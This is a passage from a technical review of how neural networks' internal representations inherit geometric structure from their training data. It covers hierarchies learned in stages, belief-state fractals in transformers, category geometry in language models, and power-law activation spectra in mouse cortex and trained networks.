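| 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Paired classes ended up at right angles, while the angles between different pairs varied from run to run. Global correlations fixed the order of all the classes. The learner was the same in all three conditions, so its biases can't explain the rise in the score from 0.18 to 0.92. But the score compares particular classes, so it can be low even when every run produces the same shape, if different classes are at the corners.

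The agreement affected adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Attacks designed for one network also worked on another 5% of the time with uncorrelated data, 33% with paired data and 98% with global correlations.

When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class a direction perpendicular to all the others. In these small models, the data determine the arrangement only if the features are correlated and the layer has too few dimensions to make them all perpendicular.

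Image classifiers follow this pattern less consistently. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, agreement between runs fell from 0.99 with two dimensions to 0.80 with ten, as expected. But for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 0.90 with 40 dimensions to 0.99 with 200. Using fewer dimensions made the overlaps larger on both datasets, but made them more consistent between runs only on CIFAR-10.

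The relevant correlations are also not simply those between the image labels. Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on millions of other photographs on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of bottleneck. It classified almost every image correctly, and its class vectors were evenly spaced in an order that changed from run to run. In the researchers' view, networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone had the same order because they all had difficulty separating the same classes. In the fine-tuned network, the earlier layers had removed the similarity between those classes before the bottleneck.

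### Structure without correlated inputs

Networks that learn modular addition place numbers on circles, although no pair of numbers occurs together more often than any other pair. Prieto and colleagues explain such cases by distinguishing presence-coding features, which indicate whether something such as the word "December" is present, from value-coding features, which represent a quantity such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. If a network needs two coordinates for its task, plotting its representations along the two directions that encode them produces a map, even without superposition.

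They tested this by training a network to predict in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another. The data used the 1,000 largest cities, and each pair appeared only once, so the inputs contained no co-occurrence pattern to copy. A linear probe still explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of held-out cities. Keeping only the directions in the network's representations that encode the coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, and removing only those directions lowered it to 22%. They ran the same test on the sines and cosines in a network trained on addition mod 113, much as Nanda and colleagues had. Accuracy was 94% when only those directions were kept and 3% when only they were removed.

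The map is contained in the targets, not in which inputs occur together. The correct answers show which of two cities is farther north or west, and enough of these answers largely determine the map.

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a structure matches how its features occur together. The check works well when co-occurrence is absent by design, as it is here. It is less decisive for a language model's map of cities, because nearby cities appear together in text and their coordinates also help answer questions about them.

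## Hierarchies and hidden states in the source of the data

The network that learned compass directions between cities got its map from the answers it was trained on, and a network can learn a tree of categories the same way. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks that learn to list the properties of plants and animals. Each item is input as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the item's own position and zeros elsewhere. The input for "canary" is therefore as far from "salmon" as from "oak", and any similarity between items has to come from their properties.

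### A tree with four items

Suppose that a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The number of properties that each pair shares is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 7, represents what all the items share. The eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 3, separates animals from plants. The eigenvectors that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose each have eigenvalue 1. The square roots of these eigenvalues, 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1, are the singular values of the table of items and properties. They measure how strongly each distinction appears in the data.

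The network is linear and has one hidden layer. If the starting weights are small, training treats each distinction almost separately. Let $s$ be its singular value, and let $c$ and $d$ be its strengths in the two layers of weights, so that the network as a whole expresses it with strength $a=cd$. Gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12(s-cd)^2$ gives

$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt}=d\,(s-cd),\qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt}=c\,(s-cd),$$

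where $\tau$ sets the time scale. If $c$ and $d$ start equal they stay equal, and

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a),\qquad a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}.$$

The curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. The distinction reaches half its final strength after about $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{a_0}$. With $\tau=1$ and a starting strength $a_0$ of 0.0001, that takes 1.9 units of time for what all items share, 2.8 for the distinction between animals and plants, and 4.6 for the two finest distinctions.

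Between the last two stages, the network makes a mistake that its training data never contained. It has learned that canaries fly and that canaries and salmon are both animals, but it doesn't yet distinguish them. Its prediction that salmon fly rises to about 0.43, where 1 means yes, and then falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones.

A shallow linear network, which has a single layer of weights, learns the same table of properties. But the strength $b$ of each distinction follows $\tau\,db/dt=s-b$, where $s$ is its singular value. If the strengths start at zero, every distinction is half learned after $0.69\tau$, whatever its singular value, and the network's output never wrongly indicates that salmon can fly.

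The order of learning is not specific to the four-item toy table. Saxe and colleagues also generated properties by passing each one down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of a change on every branch, and proved that broader splits then have larger singular values. Other data can reverse the order. If neighbouring categories are so different that their similarity is negative, a finer distinction can have a larger singular value than a broader one, and the network then learns the finer one first. The network thus inherits the tree from the targets, while the singular values, the depth of the network and the small starting weights together cause it to learn in stages.

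Initialization also affects the learned representation. When the starting weights were small, the hidden-layer similarities between items were nearly the same across networks and matched the tree. Networks with large starting weights learned to give the same answers, but their hidden-layer similarities differed from one run to the next.

### The same tree under other learning rules

Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, kept the data and the network fixed and changed the learning rule. Their data set has eight one-hot items and 15 properties arranged in a tree. They varied the strength of feedback from the output layer to the hidden layer and the strength of a Hebbian term, the kind of rule that Linsker used. Gradient descent corresponds to both strengths being close to zero.

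A large range of these rules brought the training error to zero, so the networks gave identical answers. Inside, they differed:

- Near gradient descent, the hidden layer reflected the tree, and the network learned the broad distinctions first.
- With strong negative feedback, the hidden layer emphasized animals against plants.
- With strong positive feedback, it emphasized the finest distinctions, such as oak against pine.
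- With a strong Hebbian term, the similarities in the hidden layer no longer reflected the tree.

The last result makes sense because the Hebbian term does not depend on the targets, and the one-hot inputs contain no tree. Cao and colleagues point out that Hebbian learning might well find a hierarchy if the inputs had one. Their experiment is a case of selection, because the targets contain every level of the tree and the learning rule determines which levels dominate the hidden layer.

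### Synonyms in an artificial grammar

In these examples, some property directly marks each branch of the tree, as movement marks animals. Grammatical categories are harder to find because a sentence contains words but no labels such as "noun phrase". Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built an artificial version of this problem, the random hierarchy model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*.

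The model starts from one of $n_c$ class labels. A rule replaces the label with a string of $s$ high-level symbols, further rules replace each of those with $s$ lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels. Every symbol has $m$ alternative rules, drawn at random when the grammar is made. Strings that can replace the same symbol are synonyms, and no string can replace two different symbols. The network receives only the bottom row of symbols and must predict the class.

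With $L=3$, $s=2$ and eight classes, symbols per level and rules per symbol, each input has eight symbols, and there are $8^8$ or about 16.8 million possible inputs. Deep convolutional networks needed only about

$$P^*=n_c\,m^L$$

training examples, which here is 4,096. Fully connected networks did similarly well if they had more than $L$ layers.

To see how the networks did this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's representation changed, relative to the distance between the representations of two unrelated inputs. The change dropped sharply at around $P^*$ training examples. Swapping the lowest-level synonyms barely changed the representations from the second layer on, swapping those one level up barely changed them from the third layer on, and so on. The layers had in effect recovered the hidden symbols, which never appear in the data.

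Synonyms, meaning strings that replace the same symbol, can be identified by counting how often each string appears with each class. Within any class, synonyms are equally frequent, while other strings usually have different frequencies. If each level has $v$ symbols, these differences have a relative size of about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$. With $P$ examples, chance fluctuations in the counts have a relative size of about $\sqrt{n_c mv/P}$. The two are equal when $P=n_c m^L$, which is the number of examples that the deep networks needed. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that, in a simplified network, one step of gradient descent changes the weights for each string by an amount that depends only on these counts, so synonyms end up with the same representation.

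When the rules made every string equally common in every class, deep networks stayed close to guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The data still followed a grammar, but strings no longer correlated with labels. On the original data, networks with one hidden layer and deep networks in the lazy regime both needed a sizeable fraction of all inputs. The grouping of synonyms therefore requires both correlations between strings and labels in the data and a deep network that changes its features.

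### Beliefs about a hidden state

A grammar's hidden symbols are fixed once the sentence is complete. In other processes the hidden state keeps changing, and predicting the next token requires a running estimate of it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers keep such an estimate. They generated text with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step.

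One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. With one choice of its two parameters, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's favourite token with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can update a belief $\eta$, the list of probabilities of the three states, by Bayes' rule:

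$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(z)}}{\eta\,T^{(z)}\mathbf 1}.$$

The matrix $T^{(z)}$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token $z$, and the denominator makes the result add up to 1. The observer starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) after an A. If a B follows, the belief becomes (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). If another A follows instead, it becomes (0.73, 0.13, 0.13).

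Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token squeezes the whole set of possible beliefs towards one corner. Repeating this produces copies within copies, so the beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional final representations to the correct beliefs. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, which sharpened gradually during training and also appeared for the 80% of sequences left out of the regression. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of fitting.

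For Mess3, though, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief. A second process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are equal. Different beliefs about the position in this cycle often give the same prediction for the next bit, so this process separates beliefs from predictions. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31). The belief geometry was spread over several layers, none of which contained all of it.

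Any two bits in this second process are uncorrelated, so a table of co-occurrences shows no structure, and the geometry can't come from the kind of statistic that puts the months on a circle. The geometry is still inherited from the process, because one can compute it from the probabilities of all possible continuations without training a network, and it changes when the process changes. Shai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which recurrent networks learned the same geometry. However, the probabilities of all continuations are an extremely rich statistic, and the finding is more informative about what optimal prediction requires than about any simple property of the text.

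Accurate prediction doesn't require a network to represent the beliefs in a form that linear regression can recover. A transformer built by hand predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so something about training makes the linear form more likely.

A good regression score alone is weak evidence of learning. In related processes with two interacting parts, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 before any training and at least 0.998 afterwards. A transformer with random weights still retains information about which tokens came recently, and those tokens largely determine the belief. Training adds the remaining precision, which captures the fine detail of the fractal.

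### How attention bends the triangle

Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, each update starting from the last, whereas attention processes all earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how this difference affects the beliefs in a one-layer transformer.

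Suppose each token adds a correction to the starting belief, regardless of the other tokens, and the correction shrinks by a fixed factor with every step. For Mess3 this factor is $1-3x$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to a particular other state, so it is 0.55 in the example. After A and then B, the sum is (0.35, 0.53, 0.13) instead of the correct (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The beliefs computed this way for all sequences form a different fractal from the correct one, and Piotrowski and colleagues found this different fractal in the representations just after attention. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, transforms it into the correct fractal. The predicted intermediate shape fits best when the tokens are only moderately informative about the states.

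If $x$ is larger than 1/3, the factor is negative and the corrections have to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with a single attention head, the unit that computes one set of these weights, learned an incomplete version of the geometry and predicted less well. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. So the final geometry follows the data, but the architecture determines the intermediate geometry and whether the network reaches the final one.

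### Splitting a hidden state into parts

Real text depends on many hidden things at once, such as the topic, the language and the speaker's mood. A joint belief about two three-state processes is a list of nine probabilities that sum to one, so eight numbers specify it. If the processes are independent, each joint probability is the product of the probabilities for each process, and two numbers per process are enough. For five such processes, independence reduces the number of dimensions from 242 to 10.

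In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five such processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in a token shows that it has five parts. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the network's representations fell to about 10, whereas a joint representation of the five processes would need 135. Larger networks, with enough room for all 242 dimensions of the joint representation, behaved similarly.

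This separation matches the data, since the parts are independent once the tokens are known. Shai and colleagues then made the parts slightly dependent, so that keeping them separate reduces accuracy somewhat. The networks still kept them separate early in training and added the missing dimensions only later. The researchers interpret this as an inductive bias towards splitting the world into parts. Alternatively, if the separate parts account for most of what is predictable, gradient descent may learn them first for the same reason that it learns to distinguish animals from plants before it learns to distinguish canaries from salmon.

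Each of these processes has only a few hidden states. For natural language, the full set of beliefs would need far more dimensions than a model has, and nobody can compute the correct beliefs to compare with the model's. Whether language models keep a compressed version is an open question.

### Right angles and simplices in language models

Hierarchies in language models are easier to check, because dictionaries list them. WordNet, a database of English, records that a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) estimated a vector for each WordNet category from the unembeddings of the words in it. They argued that switching from "bird" to "fish" shouldn't change the probability that the text is about an animal. The step from "animal" to "bird" should then be perpendicular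 to the vector for "animal", and they found that such steps are nearly perpendicular. They also found that sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data give similar results. In the LessWrong version, they conclude more bluntly that these patterns appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

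The part of the objection about simplices is the easier one. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle. Four points almost always form a tetrahedron in a space with at least three dimensions, and Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions.

A "category" of randomly chosen words passes the right-angle test as well as "bird" does. In so many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Suppose six words have exactly perpendicular vectors of length 1, the parent category is the average of all six, and the child is the average of any two. The dot product of child and parent is 1/6, and so is the dot product of the parent with itself. The step from parent to child therefore has a dot product of 1/6 − 1/6 = 0 with the parent, whichever two words are chosen. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than an average, but they also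 compute parent and child from overlapping sets of words.

The toy example also predicts a result in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that at first seems to show the right angles are meaningful. Nava and Wyart gave each child a randomly chosen parent, and the cosine moved well away from zero. In the toy example, if the parent is the average of six other words, the cosine between the step and the parent is −0.5. The test detects whether the parent's words include the child's, but not whether those words belong together.

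In a better test from the same paper, Nava and Wyart found that the normalized co-occurrence $M$ of two words falls roughly exponentially with their distance $d$ in the WordNet tree. For a small tree of organisms, the fit is $M=1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. Since $M$ depends only on distance, swapping two sibling branches leaves the table of co-occurrences unchanged. This symmetry fixes the eigenvectors, as the symmetry under calendar shifts does for months. Each eigenvector either contrasts two sibling branches or varies only with depth. With the fitted values, the contrast between plants and animals has an eigenvalue of 2.7, while the contrasts between flowers and trees and between birds and fish each have an eigenvalue of 1.8. Broader splits therefore have larger eigenvalues, as they do in Saxe and colleagues' data.

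Nava and Wyart tested this prediction on thousands of small trees sampled from WordNet. The leading eigenvectors of both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings matched it much better with the real assignment of words to vectors than with a random one. Random categories can't pass this test, because shuffling preserves the vectors' dimensions and general geometry. The order from broad to fine is therefore good evidence of inheritance from co-occurrence, but the right angles and simplices show very little.

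Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that usefulness doesn't drive the geometry. Their results show that a language model can arrange hierarchies this way without a special mechanism, but don't rule one out. Nava and Wyart also left out ambiguous words, which a model has to place by context. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines the intermediate layers, where context has an effect, and includes names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". In those layers, linear maps can predict the representation of a broader category from that of a narrower one. This structure is looser and doesn't require right angles.

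## Power-law spectra of activations

Researchers have studied how fast the eigenvalues fall, as well as their order, which in a tree of categories runs from broad splits to fine ones. The decline is often close to a power law in both brains and artificial networks, and often in their inputs too. In photographs, the power of a wave is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its spatial frequency, and the number of waves up to a given frequency grows as the square of that frequency, so the variance of the $k$-th principal component falls roughly as $1/k$. The simplest explanation for a power law in a representation is that the network passes on the spectrum of its inputs, and an experiment on mice tested this directly.

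### Whitened images in the mouse cortex

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in awake mice that viewed about 2,800 photographs twice each. A neuron's response to the same image varies between showings, so the researchers had to separate signal from noise. They found the principal components of one set of responses, then multiplied each image's position along a component in the first showing by its position in the second. Averaging these products over images cancels noise that is independent between showings. The remaining variance along the $k$th component fell roughly as $1/k$.

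Photographs also have a spectrum with an exponent of roughly 1, but the exponent of the mice's neural responses stayed near 1 when they saw whitened images. A linear network can't do this. Suppose it multiplies each principal component of the image by a fixed factor and its output has an exponent of 1 for photographs. Whitening lowers the input's exponent from about 1 to 0, so it would lower the output's exponent by the same amount and leave the output with a roughly flat spectrum.

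The cortical power law is therefore not inherited from the covariance of the images on the screen. It could still depend on natural images in other ways. The mice had grown up with ordinary vision, and whitening the test images doesn't change the wiring they had already developed. Whitened photographs also contain edges.

### A limit on roughness

Stringer and colleagues proposed that the exponent reflects a limit on how rough a neural code can be. The limit is easiest to derive for stimuli on a ring, such as stripes at different angles. Suppose the response consists of waves with $n$ cycles around the ring, and the $n$-th wave has variance $n^{-\alpha}$. Turning the stripes slightly changes the $n$-th wave at a rate proportional to $n$, so the mean squared rate of change of the whole response is proportional to

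$$\sum_n n^2\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

This sum is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than 3. If the stimuli vary in $d$ dimensions, the number of waves up to frequency $f$ grows as $f^d$. The $k$-th wave then has a frequency of about $k^{1/d}$, and the condition becomes

$$\alpha > 1+\frac{2}{d}.$$

When $\alpha$ is too small, nearby stimuli produce very different responses. With $\alpha=2$ on the ring, the squared distance between two responses is proportional to the angle between the stimuli. Moving the stimuli a hundred times closer together therefore brings the responses only ten times closer, whereas in a smooth code they would also be a hundred times closer.

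The limit is 3 for one dimension, 1.5 for four and 1.25 for eight, and for the many dimensions of natural photographs it is barely above 1. Stringer and colleagues tested this by showing sets of stimuli that varied in only a few dimensions, and the exponents were larger, as predicted. They also argued that a flat spectrum is efficient, because neurons with uncorrelated responses don't repeat one another's information. A spectrum with an exponent near 1 would then be the most efficient that a smooth code can have. On this account, the exponent depends on the number of dimensions in the stimuli, a property of the data, and on a need for smoothness, a property of the brain, but not on the spectrum of the images.

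Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, dispute the need for smoothness. They prove that a large population of neurons can carry information well even when its responses are very sensitive to small changes in the input. In their theory, the same critical power law results from a trade-off between the energy neurons use and the efficiency of the code.

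### Two exponents instead of one

Both theories explain an exponent close to 1, but the estimate of that exponent may be wrong. The method of Stringer and colleagues measures signal variance along the principal components of the combined signal and noise, and noise can rotate these components. Suppose the true signal has a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and strong noise lies along the diagonal between them. The components then point roughly along the two diagonals, where the signal variance is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 each, so the method gives a nearly flat spectrum instead of 4 and 1.

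Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found this bias in simulations that imitated the mouse recordings. The old method consistently gave exponents that were too small. Their own method estimates the average of the eigenvalues, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, without estimating the components. These averages can be estimated without bias even when there are fewer images than neurons. The method then fits a spectrum to them.

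A broken power law matched the averages from the seven original recordings with natural images, but no single power law did. The broken power law had an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest, whereas the old method gives a single exponent of 1.01 on the same data. The broken power law implies a code with fewer dimensions, with 357 components accounting for 75% of the signal variance, compared with 902 under a power law with an exponent of 1. Their 2025 journal article confirms the break and the steeper decline after it.

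The reanalysis is consistent with the smoothness limit, which concerns how fast the spectrum falls at high ranks, because its exponent of 1.2 is above the limit. But the spectrum is then steeper than the limit requires, and the close match between the two was the most striking evidence for the theory. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise could explain the shape instead. An efficient linear code flattens the spectrum when its input has little noise, but averages over inputs when the noise is strong, which makes the spectrum steep.

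The experiment with whitened images compared two conditions measured in the same way, so a bias in the method threatens its result less than it threatens the value of the exponent. Results from other species need more care. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) also reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques, but from the older method and only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) reports a power law in human brain scans that extends over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank.

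### A power law from random connections

A power law can also appear without any structure in the input. Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, studied the activity of mouse brains in complete darkness. Their model is a network of units that excite and inhibit one another at random and receive independent noise:

$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+Ax+\text{noise}.$$

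If the connection matrix $A$ is symmetric, the covariance of the activity is $\tfrac12(I-A)^{-1}$. An eigenvalue $a$ of $A$ therefore gives a component with variance $1/(2(1-a))$, which is very large when $a$ is close to 1. Pachitariu and colleagues scale the matrix so that its largest eigenvalue is almost exactly 1.

The eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix follow a semicircular distribution, which thins out towards its upper end. The number of eigenvalues within a distance $\delta$ of that end grows as $\delta^{3/2}$, so the $k$-th eigenvalue's distance from it is proportional to $k^{2/3}$. The variance of the $k$-th component is then proportional to $k^{-2/3}$. For example, the eighth component has about a quarter of the variance of the first. Changing the distribution of connection strengths or leaving out most of the connections hardly affects this result.

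The exponents were 0.7 to 0.85 in the cortex and in recordings from across the brain, fairly close to 2/3. The model doesn't fit the CA1 area of the hippocampus, where the exponents were 0.4 to 0.5. Random connections without symmetry give an exponent of about 1.25. The scaling is also essential, because with a largest eigenvalue of 0.9, no component can have a variance above 5 and the top of the spectrum flattens out.

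In the model, the noise has no preferred direction and nothing is learned, so the random connections and their scaling create the power law. A power law in the activity therefore need not come from a power law in the input. Pachitariu and colleagues suggest that spontaneous activity in the brain reflects something like the initialization of a network, with learning confined to the connections into and out of it. Their hypothesis concerns activity in darkness, and the study doesn't show that responses to photographs get their spectrum in the same way.

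### Random features keep the input's exponent

Random weights have a different effect in a feedforward network. Suppose a hidden layer has $N$ units with random weights and no activation function, and the inputs have variance $\lambda_k$ along their $k$-th component. When $N$ is large, the layer stretches all components by about the same factor, so its spectrum has the same exponent as the input spectrum.

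An activation function changes this only slightly. Nakamuta and Teramae cite a 2026 result by Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, who showed that random features inherit the input's exponent up to logarithmic corrections. Products of two inputs show how a logarithm can arise. If $\lambda_k=1/k$ and the inputs are independent, the product of inputs $i$ and $j$ has variance of about $1/(ij)$. There are 3,550 pairs with $ij \le 1{,}000$, so the 3,550th largest variance is about 1/1,000 instead of 1/3,550. The number of pairs with $ij \le n$ grows as $n\ln n$ rather than $n$, so the spectrum is a little flatter than that of the inputs, with a local exponent of about 0.88 around this rank.

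### What training adds

Nakamuta and Teramae calculated what happens when such a network learns. In their teacher-student setting from the first section, the input variances are $\lambda_k\propto k^{-\alpha}$ and the teacher's squared strengths are $\mu_k=\theta_k^2\propto k^{-\beta}$. The student is a linear network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,(w_i\cdot x).$$

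The simplest case keeps the second-layer weights $a_i$ at their random starting values, with variance $\sigma_a^2$, and trains only the $w_i$. Since the inputs and the teacher have the same directions, each component learns independently. If $g_k$ is the strength with which the whole network transmits component $k$, gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$\frac{dg_k}{dt}=\kappa\lambda_k(\theta_k-g_k),\qquad g_k=\theta_k\big(1-e^{-\kappa\lambda_k t}\big),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

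To reach the strength $g_k$, the first-layer weights for this component have to change by $g_k^2/\kappa$ in mean square. They start with a mean square of $\sigma_w^2$. In a very wide network the random starting weights are uncorrelated with the change, so the two mean squares add up. Multiplying the sum by the variance of the input gives the variance of the hidden layer:

$$\rho_k(t)=\underbrace{\sigma_w^2\lambda_k}_{\text{inherited}}+\underbrace{\frac{\lambda_k\mu_k}{\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\kappa\lambda_k t}\big)^2}_{\text{learned}}.$$

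The inherited term has the exponent $\alpha$. Once a component has been learned, the bracket equals 1, and the learned term falls as $k^{-(\alpha+\beta)}$. Early in training, the bracket is approximately $\kappa\lambda_k t$. Its square adds two more factors of $\lambda_k$, so the learned term falls as $k^{-(3\alpha+\beta)}$. The spectrum is this steep for a while because high-variance components contribute more once learned and are also learned faster.

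As an example, take $\lambda_k=\mu_k=1/k$, $\kappa=1$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.0001$. The local exponents are:

| Time | Rank 5 | Rank 100 | Rank 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| End of training | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The steep part of the spectrum moves from low to high ranks, and the ranks it has passed have an exponent of 2. At very high ranks, the teacher is so weak that the inherited term is still larger at the end.

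### When both layers learn

If the second layer learns too, the strongest components end up with a smaller exponent. Suppose the network has to multiply a component by 4. The first layer can contribute a factor of 4 while the second contributes 1, or each can contribute 2. The squared weight in the first layer is 16 in one case and 4 in the other. It is proportional to the square of the teacher's strength when the first layer does all the work, but only to the strength itself when both layers share it. With $S=\sigma_w^2+\sigma_a^2$ and $u_k=\gamma g_k/S$, the exact solution is

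$$\rho_k(t)=\sigma_w^2\lambda_k+\frac{\lambda_k S}{2}\Big(\sqrt{1+4u_k^2}-1\Big).$$

For small $u_k$ the learned term is proportional to $\lambda_k g_k^2$, as before. For large $u_k$ it is proportional to $\lambda_k g_k$, and since $\theta_k$ falls as $k^{-\beta/2}$, the final exponent is $\alpha+\beta/2$. The full theory therefore has four exponents:

| Which part of the solution dominates | Local exponent | With $\alpha=\beta=1$ |
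|---|---|---|
| Inherited term | $\alpha$ | 1 |
| Learned term, early in learning | $3\alpha+\beta$ | 4 |
| Learned term at the end, change mostly in the first layer | $\alpha+\beta$ | 2 |
| Learned term at the end, change in both layers | $\alpha+\beta/2$ | 1.5 |

All four regions can occur in one training run if the second layer starts with much larger weights than the first and $\gamma$ is large enough. The spectrum doesn't follow a power law between these regions or while very strong components are still being learned.

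A small $\gamma$ leads to lazy training because it amplifies the output, as the large multiplier did in the first section's toy network. The learned term then stays much smaller than the inherited term for every component, so the exponent remains $\alpha$ even though the network learns the task.

The origin of the exponent thus depends on the regime. A lazy network inherits it from the input covariance. In a network that learns features, it comes from both data and learning. The data, including the targets, determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$, while the starting weights, the output scale and the training time determine how they combine. Whitening the training inputs wouldn't necessarily remove the power law, because even with $\alpha=0$ the exponent is still $\beta$ or $\beta/2$ wherever the learned term dominates.

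### How far the theory reaches

Nakamuta and Teramae repeated the experiment with a nonlinear student. It had 8,192 ReLU hidden units and learned from 4,096 examples with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the exponent rose from 1 to 2 in the feature-learning regime, beginning at the lowest ranks, and stayed near 1 in the lazy regime.

This supports part of the theory. The simulations didn't show the exponents 4 and 1.5. The settings may explain why 1.5 was missing, since according to the linear theory only the first three components were strong enough for both layers to change substantially. The researchers measured the hidden units before applying the ReLU, when each value is still a linear function of the input, so the result shows how training reshapes the first layer's weights in a nonlinear network, but not how the ReLU then affects the spectrum.

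The theory also assumes that the inputs vary most in the directions in which the teacher is strongest, but in real data a detail with little variance can matter a great deal, as a minus sign does in a sum. It assumes an infinitely wide network and unlimited data. The exponent can change over a wide range of ranks only if the network has at least as many outputs as inputs. A classifier with ten outputs, for example, has a teacher with at most ten nonzero strengths, so in this theory learning could alter at most ten components.

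### Language models during training

Measurements show that the spectra of language models also change direction during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the exponent of the spectrum and the effective rank in OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial part of the variance, and it is lower when the spectrum is steeper.

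They found the same sequence of three phases in both families. In the "warmup" phase, the representations quickly collapse onto a few directions. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, they spread over many more, and the models' memorization of short word sequences peaks. In the last phase, variance concentrates in the leading directions again.

The first two phases resemble the theory of Nakamuta and Teramae, in which the spectrum becomes steep early in training and then partly flattens. The third phase has no counterpart in their solution, where the exponent at a given rank rises once, falls once and then stays constant. Agreement on a rise and a fall is also weak evidence for a theory that predicts particular numbers. Testing those numbers in a language model would require values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and it isn't clear what the teacher's spectrum is when the task is to predict the next word.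 Nakamuta and Teramae leave tests on large models to future work.

Li and colleagues explain the phases differently, showing that they can arise when a model minimizes the cross-entropy loss, some tokens are much more common than others, and the representation has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. The uneven frequencies come from the text, while the loss and the narrow representation belong to the learner, so the phases are again a product of both. This explanation also requires a bottleneck, which the infinitely wide network of Nakamuta and Teramae doesn't have, so the two accounts can't both fully describe the same process, even where their curves look alike.

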